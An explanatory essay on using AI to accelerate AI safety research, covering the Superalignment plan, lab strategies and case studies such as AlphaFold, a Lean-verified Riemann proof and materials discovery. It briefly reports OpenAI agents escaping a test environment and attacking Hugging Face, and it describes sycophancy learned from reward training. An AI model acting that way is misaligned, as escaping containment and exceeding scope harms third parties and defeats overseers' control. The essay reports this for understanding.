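# Using AI to speed up AI safety research

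## What AI safety research is and how the hope of automating it arose

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Many researchers hope that AI systems can soon do much of this work, proposing ideas, running experiments and reporting results with little human help. This hope matters because AI already speeds up the development of more capable AI. If safety research falls behind that development, AI systems may be the only workers fast enough to help it catch up.

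*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers that the field covers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system. Misalignment is when the system itself pursues something its makers did not intend. The hope of automating safety research mainly concerns misalignment, which is hard to remove because of how people make AI systems.

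### Deep learning, agents and benchmarks

Nearly all current AI comes from deep learning. Engineers set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A program then runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts each number in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows or can fully work them out afterwards. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed", and that the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

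A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. To turn the model into an agent, programmers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. The model receives a goal, writes a command, reads the output and writes the next command, sometimes for hours.

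Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites SWE-bench as an example. Each task gives the model the code of a real software project and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable substitute for something people care about but can't measure directly. SWE-bench scores are a close proxy because users want working software, but in safety the gap between what is measured and what matters is often wider.

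### Alignment and capabilities

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Training by reward makes this difficult because the behavior that earns reward can differ from the behavior the developers intended. Suppose a company trains a chatbot by showing people pairs of answers and rewarding whichever answer they prefer. A user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and one answer points out the flaw while the other praises the plan. Some raters prefer the praise, and over many thousands of comparisons the training strengthens flattery along with accuracy. The finished model tells users what they want to hear, although nobody at the company wanted that. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) lists it with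 deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) among the failures that public benchmarks can already measure.

Sycophancy shows up in ordinary use, so developers can look for it. Behaviour in situations unlike anything in training is harder to foresee, and Pachocki regards this problem of generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment. In the summer of 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to Pachocki, the agents obeyed a ban on manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were out of scope and contrary to the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

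Developers mostly answer such failures with more training. Often a second AI system judges the model's actions against a written set of principles, and the training rewards the model accordingly. Pachocki thinks this works very well in the average case but is brittle, because it relies on training having covered situations similar enough to the new one. Developers also shape the text the model learns from, so that well-behaved patterns of thought come naturally to it. The weakness of that approach is that heavy training on very hard objectives can teach a model to distort its well-meaning reasoning to permit whatever achieves the objective.

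Alignment research addresses these problems by studying how to make AI systems aligned and how to tell whether they are, for example by testing whether a model deceives its users. Capabilities research, such as finding a cheaper way to train a large network, makes AI systems able to do more, whatever people use them for. Much work does both. Training on human preferences, the method in the chatbot example, is an alignment technique that was also key to making the first AI assistants useful. Pachocki cites it as evidence that progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". The overlap extends to automating alignment research, since an AI system that is good at machine learning experiments can be used just as readily for capabilities research.

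### From Good's remark to the Superalignment team

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. The process in which AI systems design and build their own successors is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the 2000s and 2010s Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made it a central concern of alignment research, because people might lose control of a system that improves faster than they can follow. The hope of automating alignment research rests on the same idea, since machines that can do the research that makes AI more capable may also be able to do the research that makes it safe.

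Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, turned this into a concrete proposal on 29 March 2022, in a post titled "A minimal viable product for alignment" on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. In business, a minimal viable product is the simplest version of a product that is already useful. Leike proposed building an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. People would then not have to find a permanent solution on their own. The system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts either, because it could work faster and try many more things in parallel. Leike thought the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation make progress on alignment by spending money on computing power. The proposal also relied on the expectation that people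 can judge alignment ideas more easily than they can produce good ones. Leike acknowledged from the start that such a system might be close to one that speeds up AI development more than it speeds up alignment.

An obvious objection is that an AI system must already be aligned before it can be trusted with alignment research. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a forum post about the plan, responds with the example of compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates. They first write a crude version in another language, use that to produce the next version, and so on. Existing methods such as training on human preferences would serve as the crude first version. The post adds that the first automated researcher has to be easier to align than the far more capable systems that come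 later. Otherwise, the plan replaces one unsolved problem with another that is just as hard.

OpenAI adopted the plan on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Its leaders were Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Existing alignment methods relied on people supervising AI, and OpenAI expected that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. AI systems would help people evaluate work too difficult for them to judge alone. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the network. As a final check, the team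 would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

The team gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. A solution had to include evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but not of any it acquired later.

That same month, Leike said on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that to keep up with very rapid AI progress, automated researchers would have to do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week". *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* calculates that doing even one thousand years of work in a week means a speed-up of 52,000 times. Even if AI systems finished their share instantly, people could do only one hour of work in every 52,000, so AI would have to do about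 99.998% of it. In a more modest arrangement, AI systems write research papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a human researcher spends one hour checking each paper. The checking time limits the speed-up to 100 times, or roughly two years of research a week. Neither arrangement was close in 2023, when OpenAI had tried GPT-4, its best model, on alignment research and found it of little use.

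Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team less than a year into its planned four. Bloomberg reported on 28 May that Leike was joining Anthropic.

### What the labs say now

OpenAI kept the aim but set new dates for it. In the autumn of 2025 it announced that it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it now plans to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached the first goal. OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

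OpenAI set this goal, worded the definition and did the measuring. Its own figures show that the phrase "under human direction" is an important qualification. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The figures are decent evidence that AI research now has a capable assistant, but they cover OpenAI's whole research organisation without separating alignment from capabilities, so they don't show how much of the help goes to alignment.

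OpenAI gives alignment as one reason for going further: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." Pachocki considers building such a researcher, and working with it on alignment, by far the most urgent of the company's three priorities. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but puts self-improvement and automated alignment research first. In the same essay, Pachocki warns that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume safety work will keep pace.

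Kahn considered this reasoning circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Leike's original scheme avoids this problem in theory, since it requires each generation of AI to be only trustworthy enough to help with the next. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can establish that a given generation is that trustworthy.

Anthropic gives a similar reason in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (28 August 2026), a post about experiments in which Claude did alignment research. It argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating this research "becomes increasingly important to let safety research keep pace". Anthropic is more reserved about letting AI direct the work. In *When AI builds itself*, it judged that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain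 in choosing which goals to pursue.

Neither company relies on automation alone. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic published that assessment on 4 June 2026, the company also called for an option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Pachocki and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have proposed an international organisation that could slow development when needed, according to the news site The Decoder.

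Google DeepMind gives automation a smaller role. According to The Decoder, when the lab presented its 2025 approach, it contrasted its strategy with OpenAI's and argued that automated alignment research should be a supporting tool rather than the central goal. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote on behalf of the lab's safety team in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the approach has changed little in outline since then. Neither that post nor its companion, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026), gives a date or a programme for automating alignment research.

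The team nevertheless plans for a world in which AI does research. Farquhar and Shah explained that it typically worries about a system with roughly human-level "raw intelligence" that greatly accelerates progress through other advantages, such as speed. The team used to avoid working on the alignment of current Gemini models, Google's main AI systems, because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now does this work, partly because Gemini models of the near future might themselves drive AI research. Google DeepMind, then, sees the automated researcher mainly as a system that people have to align, and only secondarily as a source of help with alignment.

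## What makes a scientific problem solvable by machine learning

Much of the optimism about automated alignment research comes from what machine learning has done in other sciences. The best-known success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who heads the lab, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) said a problem suits AI if it meets three conditions. It should have a huge space of possible answers, a clear score to optimise, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. The cases below suggest a fourth condition, which is a reliable check of the finished answer that takes few resources.

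### What each condition contributes

Machine learning is worthwhile when a problem has too many possible answers for a computer to try them all. A computer could check a few thousand candidates, but the board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far more than there are atoms in the universe, so a program has to learn which positions to examine.

The program uses the score to determine which of two candidates is better. A computer must be able to calculate the score without human input, because training may repeat the comparison millions of times. In Go, the score is whether the game ends in a win.

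A program can learn from data or a simulator. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could improve by playing against itself because the rules of Go are a perfect simulator of the game. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo and the lab's later scientific systems all learn a model of their environment from data or simulation, then use it to guide a search towards high-scoring answers.

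A score guides the search and can be approximate, while a check shows whether the final answer is right. The two are the same in Go, but not in fields such as drug research. A program can score a molecule by estimating how tightly it binds to a protein, but only tests in living things show whether it treats the disease.

Even a low error rate in the score can be a serious problem when checking candidates is slow. Suppose a program screens a million candidates, of which 1,000 are good, and its score passes every good one but also one in 200 of the bad ones. About 5,000 bad candidates then pass along with the 1,000 good ones, so only one in six of those that pass is good. Checking all 6,000 would take less than two hours at one second each, but more than a century if each took a chemist a week.

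### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1972 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. If so, the sequence of amino acids fixes the shape, and a program could in principle work out the shape from the sequence. But Hassabis cites an estimate of about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein, so trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take years.

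Biologists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment and had collected about 170,000 of them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold was trained on these structures. It predicted each protein's structure from its sequence, and the structure found by experiment served as the correct answer. The designers also built in existing knowledge of physics and evolution. For instance, if two positions in a protein tend to change together across related species, they are probably close together in the folded shape. The network then fed its prediction back through itself several times, refining it on each pass.

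The field also had a trustworthy test. Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed in a contest called CASP to predict protein structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. This makes it a held-out test, meaning one on material that wasn't used to develop the competing systems. To be useful to experimenters, predictions needed an average error below one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. After a decade of slow progress, the first AlphaFold moved the field forward in 2018. DeepMind then redesigned the system, and the organisers declared the problem solved after AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy in the 2020 contest.

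DeepMind has since predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins, and put them in a free database. According to Hassabis, more than two million researchers in 190 countries had used AlphaFold by December 2024. They have used it to study antibiotic resistance, plastic-digesting enzymes and the nuclear pore complex, the large gateway through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Such wide use is good evidence that the predictions are useful, but not that biology as a whole has sped up.

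Nobody has checked most of the 200 million structures AlphaFold predicted by experiment. Researchers rely on them because AlphaFold did well on structures it had never seen, and because they can still test a particular prediction if a project depends on it. This was possible because experimenters had already built an archive of 170,000 structures by the time AlphaFold arrived, even though checking each one was expensive. A field without such an archive can't make up for it by using a larger network.

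### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has a cheaper kind of check, and in November 2026 it allowed mathematicians to accept a proof that none of them could read. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1, this is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, the extended function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is exactly 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if the hypothesis is true, mathematicians can predict how many primes lie below any given number with the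 tightest possible limit on the error. For primes up to *x*, the error is at most about the square root of *x* multiplied by a much smaller logarithmic factor.

Finding a proof means searching an immense space, because a mathematician can apply any of thousands of known results at every step. A proof assistant makes this search easier to automate. Lean, the most widely used one in this work, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out every definition and step of an argument. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A model can have every intermediate result checked this way, so it gets a score long before the proof is finished. The model can also learn from the existing mathematical literature and from Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics written in Lean.

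On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis and an extension of it to a wider family of functions. Alpöge chose the line of attack, and Claude worked out much of the argument in areas outside Alpöge's expertise. He released the proof only as Lean code, without a paper. The code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

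People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and Maier notes that nearly all of them are wrong. Experts normally take months to check a major proof, according to the mathematician Kit Yates in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). This time it took about a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

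They had to establish four things. First, the formal statement had to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and Mathlib already contained a version that experts had vetted. Second, the code had to compile without errors, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines. Third, the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines had to be exactly the one in Mathlib, so two independent tools compared them. Fourth, the proof itself had to be valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it, and two of these checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an invalid proof. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate check and found that the results depend on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

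People have been slower to understand the proof. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Alpöge first said an ordinary written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, cut the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, with a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the compact edition, and all of them accepted it.

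Mathematicians can be more certain that the theorem is true than they are of many results in journals, but they are still working out why it is true, and a shorter formal proof doesn't explain that. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a short derivation but also leaves one of the key estimates unproved.

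A good check thus lets people use an answer they can't follow, which they would need to do if AI systems did alignment research beyond human understanding. Lean removed the need to read the proof, but people still had to read the statement and agree that it correctly expressed the problem. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, since its statement fits in a few lines and number theorists have agreed on its meaning for over a century.

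### Physics calculations and physics research

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean for most of their work, but they can check many calculations by comparing the final number with a known answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 such problems from current theoretical physics, with answers that were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. Contributors often took a problem from one of their own recent papers and changed it enough that knowing the old answer would not help in finding the new one. A world expert in the relevant specialty would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and other physicists would need much longer.

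For example, one problem on black holes and quantum information requires the solver to find an earlier paper on a similar set-up in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, and solve them numerically, taking care near the points where the equations break down. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 problems correctly, using web search and code but no human hints. The whole run cost $116, or less than $3 a problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both models scored 46, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature. Each agent attempted the set only once, so a difference of a few problems means little. The one problem that no model solved required finding an equation that would produce a given curve.

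An answer key written by people can contain mistakes, and a strong enough model will sometimes be right where the key is wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong than they did in the end. When they went back to the experts who had set those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was right. Here the experts could find out which answer was right by redoing the calculation.

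Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist extends an existing result with known techniques. Before there is a calculation to check, someone has to find a theory worth studying, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. The researchers think, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler but equally interesting question when the first proves too hard.

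*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) does measure something close to it. For this benchmark, 42 physicists turned their own research projects into 56 tasks, each based on at least two weeks of work. The agent receives the sort of brief that a senior scientist might give at the start of a project. It then has to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. It passes only if its numerical results are correct and the paper meets every requirement that the task's author considers essential to its scientific validity.

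Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2%. The tougher standard for the papers explains only part of the drop from 98% on TheoPhysEval, since GPT-6 Astra's numerical results alone were correct in only 39% of attempts. The tasks are also open-ended and much longer, and both contribute to the drop. Scores are rising fast. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7.1% of its attempts.

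The reasons for failure are more informative than the pass rates. The physicists reviewed GPT-6 Astra's attempts and found that it rarely failed for lack of physics knowledge. Of 143 failures, 48% involved insufficiently rigorous reasoning and 34% involved poor intuition about what mattered, and a single attempt could fail in several ways. The agent often checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake. On TheoPhysEval, an outside answer would catch this error. Open-ended research may have no outside answer, and then the agent's confidence is weak evidence that its result is correct.

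### New materials

In materials science, the space of possible materials is vast, the objective is clear, and computers can generate as much data as time allows, but the field lacks an easy way to check the results. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quotes the company's claim that this was "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

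GNoME's score for a crystal is its energy, which density functional theory estimates from the physics of electrons. A crystal will tend to break up if its atoms could reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. Otherwise, the calculation counts it as stable. Such a compound lies on the "convex hull", the boundary formed by the lowest-energy compounds that a set of elements can make. Machine learning speeds up the search for stable crystals by proposing candidates and estimating their energies much faster than the full calculation does.

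In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri examined samples of the results and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Part of the problem was that the score, based on calculated energy, did not penalize compounds for containing highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which rule out most practical uses. More than 41,000 of the roughly 385,000 structures listed as stable, about 11%, contain such elements.

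A subtler problem comes from the calculation itself, which in effect treats the crystal as being at absolute zero, with every atom in its own fixed place. Chemists make most inorganic compounds at high temperatures, where similar atoms tend to mix. In one of GNoME's predicted crystals, the metals terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although their atoms have the same charge and almost the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri argue that in a real sample the two would almost certainly share positions at random, making the crystal a variant of a known structure. They also picked ten entries at random from the full database and matched all ten to known structures. Ten is a small sample, but the whole database shows the same pattern. Its four most common types of symmetry, which cover about a third of the entries, are rare among real crystals and tend to result from artificial ordering.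 Cheetham and Seshadri still thought the method was promising and wanted chemists' knowledge built into it.

A laboratory at Berkeley called A-Lab tried to automate the missing check. Robots mix powders, heat them and shine X-rays through the product. The X-rays scatter in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares this pattern with the one expected for the target compound to determine whether the synthesis worked. If it didn't, the software changes the recipe and the robots try again. In 2023 the team reported that the lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

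In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. A-Lab's software, which was better at confirming its target than at considering alternatives, mistook them for the ordered versions that the calculations predicted. The two can produce very similar X-ray patterns, so a good match with the target doesn't show that the lab has made it. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new material must also show that known materials can't explain the data equally well.

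In a later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team re-examined the patterns by hand and found that the software had reached the right conclusion in 36 of 40 cases, with four inconclusive. The revised count is 36 compounds from 57 targets. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The correction supports the lab's claim to have made compounds, since independent reviewers assessed the re-analysis, but it gives up the claim that drew the most attention, that the compounds were new to science. The argument about mixed atoms remains partly open, because the revised figure counts partially mixed versions of a target as successes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) says that a study in this field should state whether it reports a design, a substance someone has made, a measured property or a confirmed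 claim.

More recently, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter definition of success to predictions from large public databases. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, they tried to make 34 compounds that these databases list as stable or nearly so, by melting the elements together in an electric arc, and examined the results with X-rays. Only three compounds formed a predicted, ordered structure and were also new to science. Ten formed versions with mixed atoms, and many others separated into several different substances. Arc melting is only one method, and some of the compounds that failed to form might do so under other conditions. Even so, about one success in eleven is far below what one might expect from a list of "stable compounds".

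Prediction can work much better within a narrower range of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Gautier and colleagues tried to make 16 predicted compounds from a single chemical family and succeeded with 15. Chemists understood that family well and could judge which candidates made sense. When another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, none formed. Both sets of predictions came from the same kind of calculation, so a stability score that is reliable in one family of compounds may be nearly useless in another, and only experiments can show where it is reliable.

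Those experiments have fallen far behind the predictions. The review *From prediction to realization: large language models and AI agents for inorganic materials discovery* found that AI had identified millions of theoretically stable structures, of which laboratories had made only several hundred. A ranked list of predictions can still help a chemist decide what to try first, but the number of predictions is a poor measure of discovery.

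### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a biology discovery that raises similar questions. Its researchers had about 950 Claude agents search DNA databases for 21 hours. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the agents found an unusual DNA pattern in viral genomes. The pattern appears to encode a system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

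This search covered a huge space and had plenty of data. But there is no formula for scoring how interesting a stretch of DNA is, so the agents and the people directing them had to use judgement. Other biologists can confirm that the pattern exists by looking in the same databases. Finding out what it does takes laboratory experiments, and as of early October nobody knew its function. CRISPR became important because of what it does, so the value of the new finding depends on what those experiments show.

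Credit for the discovery is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that an expert at the University of Copenhagen objected that Anthropic's finding matched the work of their team, which had been sharing its research with Claude. Hunt reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research there, called it "essentially the same finding". Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic responded that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them.

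Both accounts could be true, since scientists often reach the same result independently. The dispute is hard to settle because novelty depends on what other people knew and independence depends on what the agents had received, and DNA databases contain neither kind of information. A-Lab's claim of new materials had a similar problem, because it treated compounds as new if they weren't in certain databases, and many known compounds aren't in them.

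### How alignment fits the conditions

Parts of alignment research meet all four conditions. There is a vast space of possible training methods to search, and public benchmarks provide a score for known failures such as sycophancy. Researchers can also generate data freely, because they are studying a computer program that they can retrain and run as often as their computing resources allow. Held-out tests then give a fairly easy check of whether an improvement carries over to new cases. The central question in alignment is whether a system more capable than the people who built it will do what they intend in situations they couldn't test. For that question, only the large search space is assured. Any score measured on today's models is a proxy, and, like GNoME's energies, it may leave out what matters most. Nobody has data on how superintelligent systems behave, and an experiment to find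 out could cause the disaster that the research is meant to prevent. Lean can't verify a solution, because no one has written a formal statement of "this system is aligned" that experts accept, and even human judgement may be an unreliable substitute. AI will therefore probably help first with the alignment problems that researchers have learned to measure, and its success there is weak evidence about the rest.

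## Whether AI has made whole fields of research faster

AlphaFold shows that AI can help make discoveries, but it doesn't show whether biology as a whole now advances faster. A field can gain a few celebrated results from AI while the rest of its work continues at the same speed.

A labour speed-up is how many times faster researchers get their own work done with AI, while a progress speed-up is how many times faster the whole field advances. If AI lets a chemist analyse data in an hour instead of a week, that is a large labour speed-up. But if each experiment still takes three months, new drugs will arrive only slightly sooner.

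### Why a field speeds up less than its researchers

A formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law relates the two. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and let *s* be the factor by which AI accelerates it. The rest of the work still takes 1 − *f* of the original time, and the accelerated part takes *f*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

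total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original time, while the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole project then takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20% would limit the overall speed-up to five times.

| Share of the work accelerated | Total if that share goes 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
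|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Once AI is fast at its part of the work, using it for more of the work helps more than making it even faster. Google DeepMind provided a small real-world example in May 2025. Its AI system AlphaEvolve found a better way to do a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini models, which made the operation 23% faster. Total training time fell by only 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up about a twentieth of the total.

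The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that people keep doing the same mix of work, but neither is quite true of research. If scientists replace some slow experiments with simulations that AI has made faster, the field gains more than the formula predicts. Speeding up some steps can also create more work in the slow ones, as when AI writes papers or code that people then have to review.

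In software development, a large increase in output at one step can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) cites research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold, while software releases rose far less. Some of the extra code may be wordier than a person would have written, or may do things that nobody would previously have bothered to program.

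### Discovery rates in security, mathematics and algorithms

In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, checked the public record for signs that progress had sped up. Its researchers plotted discoveries over time and looked for a change in slope, taking January 2026 as a plausible date for AI's effects to become visible. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and the researchers warned that some mistakes probably remained.

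The clearest change was in the number of software vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) being disclosed. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 up to 24 June. For OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, the number was 6 in 2025 and 39 in 2026 up to early August. Microsoft's count was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate.

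AI clearly found many of these flaws, including at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, and it received some credit for 15 of the 36 in cURL. It was credited for only 1.3% of Microsoft's, so either people often leave AI out of the credits or something else also drove the increase. The flaws that attackers exploit matter most, and those have increased less. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that were known to have been exploited. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the 10% figure may still rise.

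In mathematics, METR found a likely but smaller acceleration. Mathematicians posted 377 papers on combinatorics to the online archive arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, but paper counts are a poor measure of value. Lists of famous open problems are a better guide, though they provide few data points. Across five such lists, AI had helped solve two problems and half of another in 2026. On one of the lists, compiled by the mathematician Ben Green, just under two problems a year had previously been solved. The Riemann hypothesis, which appears on three of the lists, was resolved in November, after METR's survey. That makes an acceleration more likely, but such events are too rare to give a reliable rate.

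Solutions to the many problems posed by Paul Erdős increased in 2024, for reasons METR could not explain, and again in 2026, when AI produced a large number of them. The size of the change is uncertain because many older solutions have uncertain dates.

METR examined seven long-running series in the third area, algorithmic optimisation, where people try to make a computer program do the same job faster or better, and found no clear change. In one, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. They have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, and the five contributions credited to AI account for little of that. In another, an AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, which is not unusually large by past standards. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, and that rate shows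 no sign of increasing. Contributors have credited a language model in only one change to its main code, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

The lack of a visible speedup in optimisation research is surprising, because optimisation meets all the conditions that made other problems suitable for machine learning: there are countless programs to try, a clear score, and a check that takes little more than running the program. METR also noted that in January 2026 researchers using a simple model and very little computing power had improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

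METR offered four possible explanations for the differences between fields. Some fields may simply spend more on AI. Anthropic, for instance, offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Compared with people, language models may also be better at some kinds of discovery than others. Some fields keep better records, which makes an acceleration easier to see. Finally, companies may keep their discoveries secret. This is a serious possibility for AI training methods, since a more efficient method gives a company an advantage only while its competitors don't have it. The flat public series are therefore weak evidence about the speed of research inside the leading labs.

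### Scientific papers

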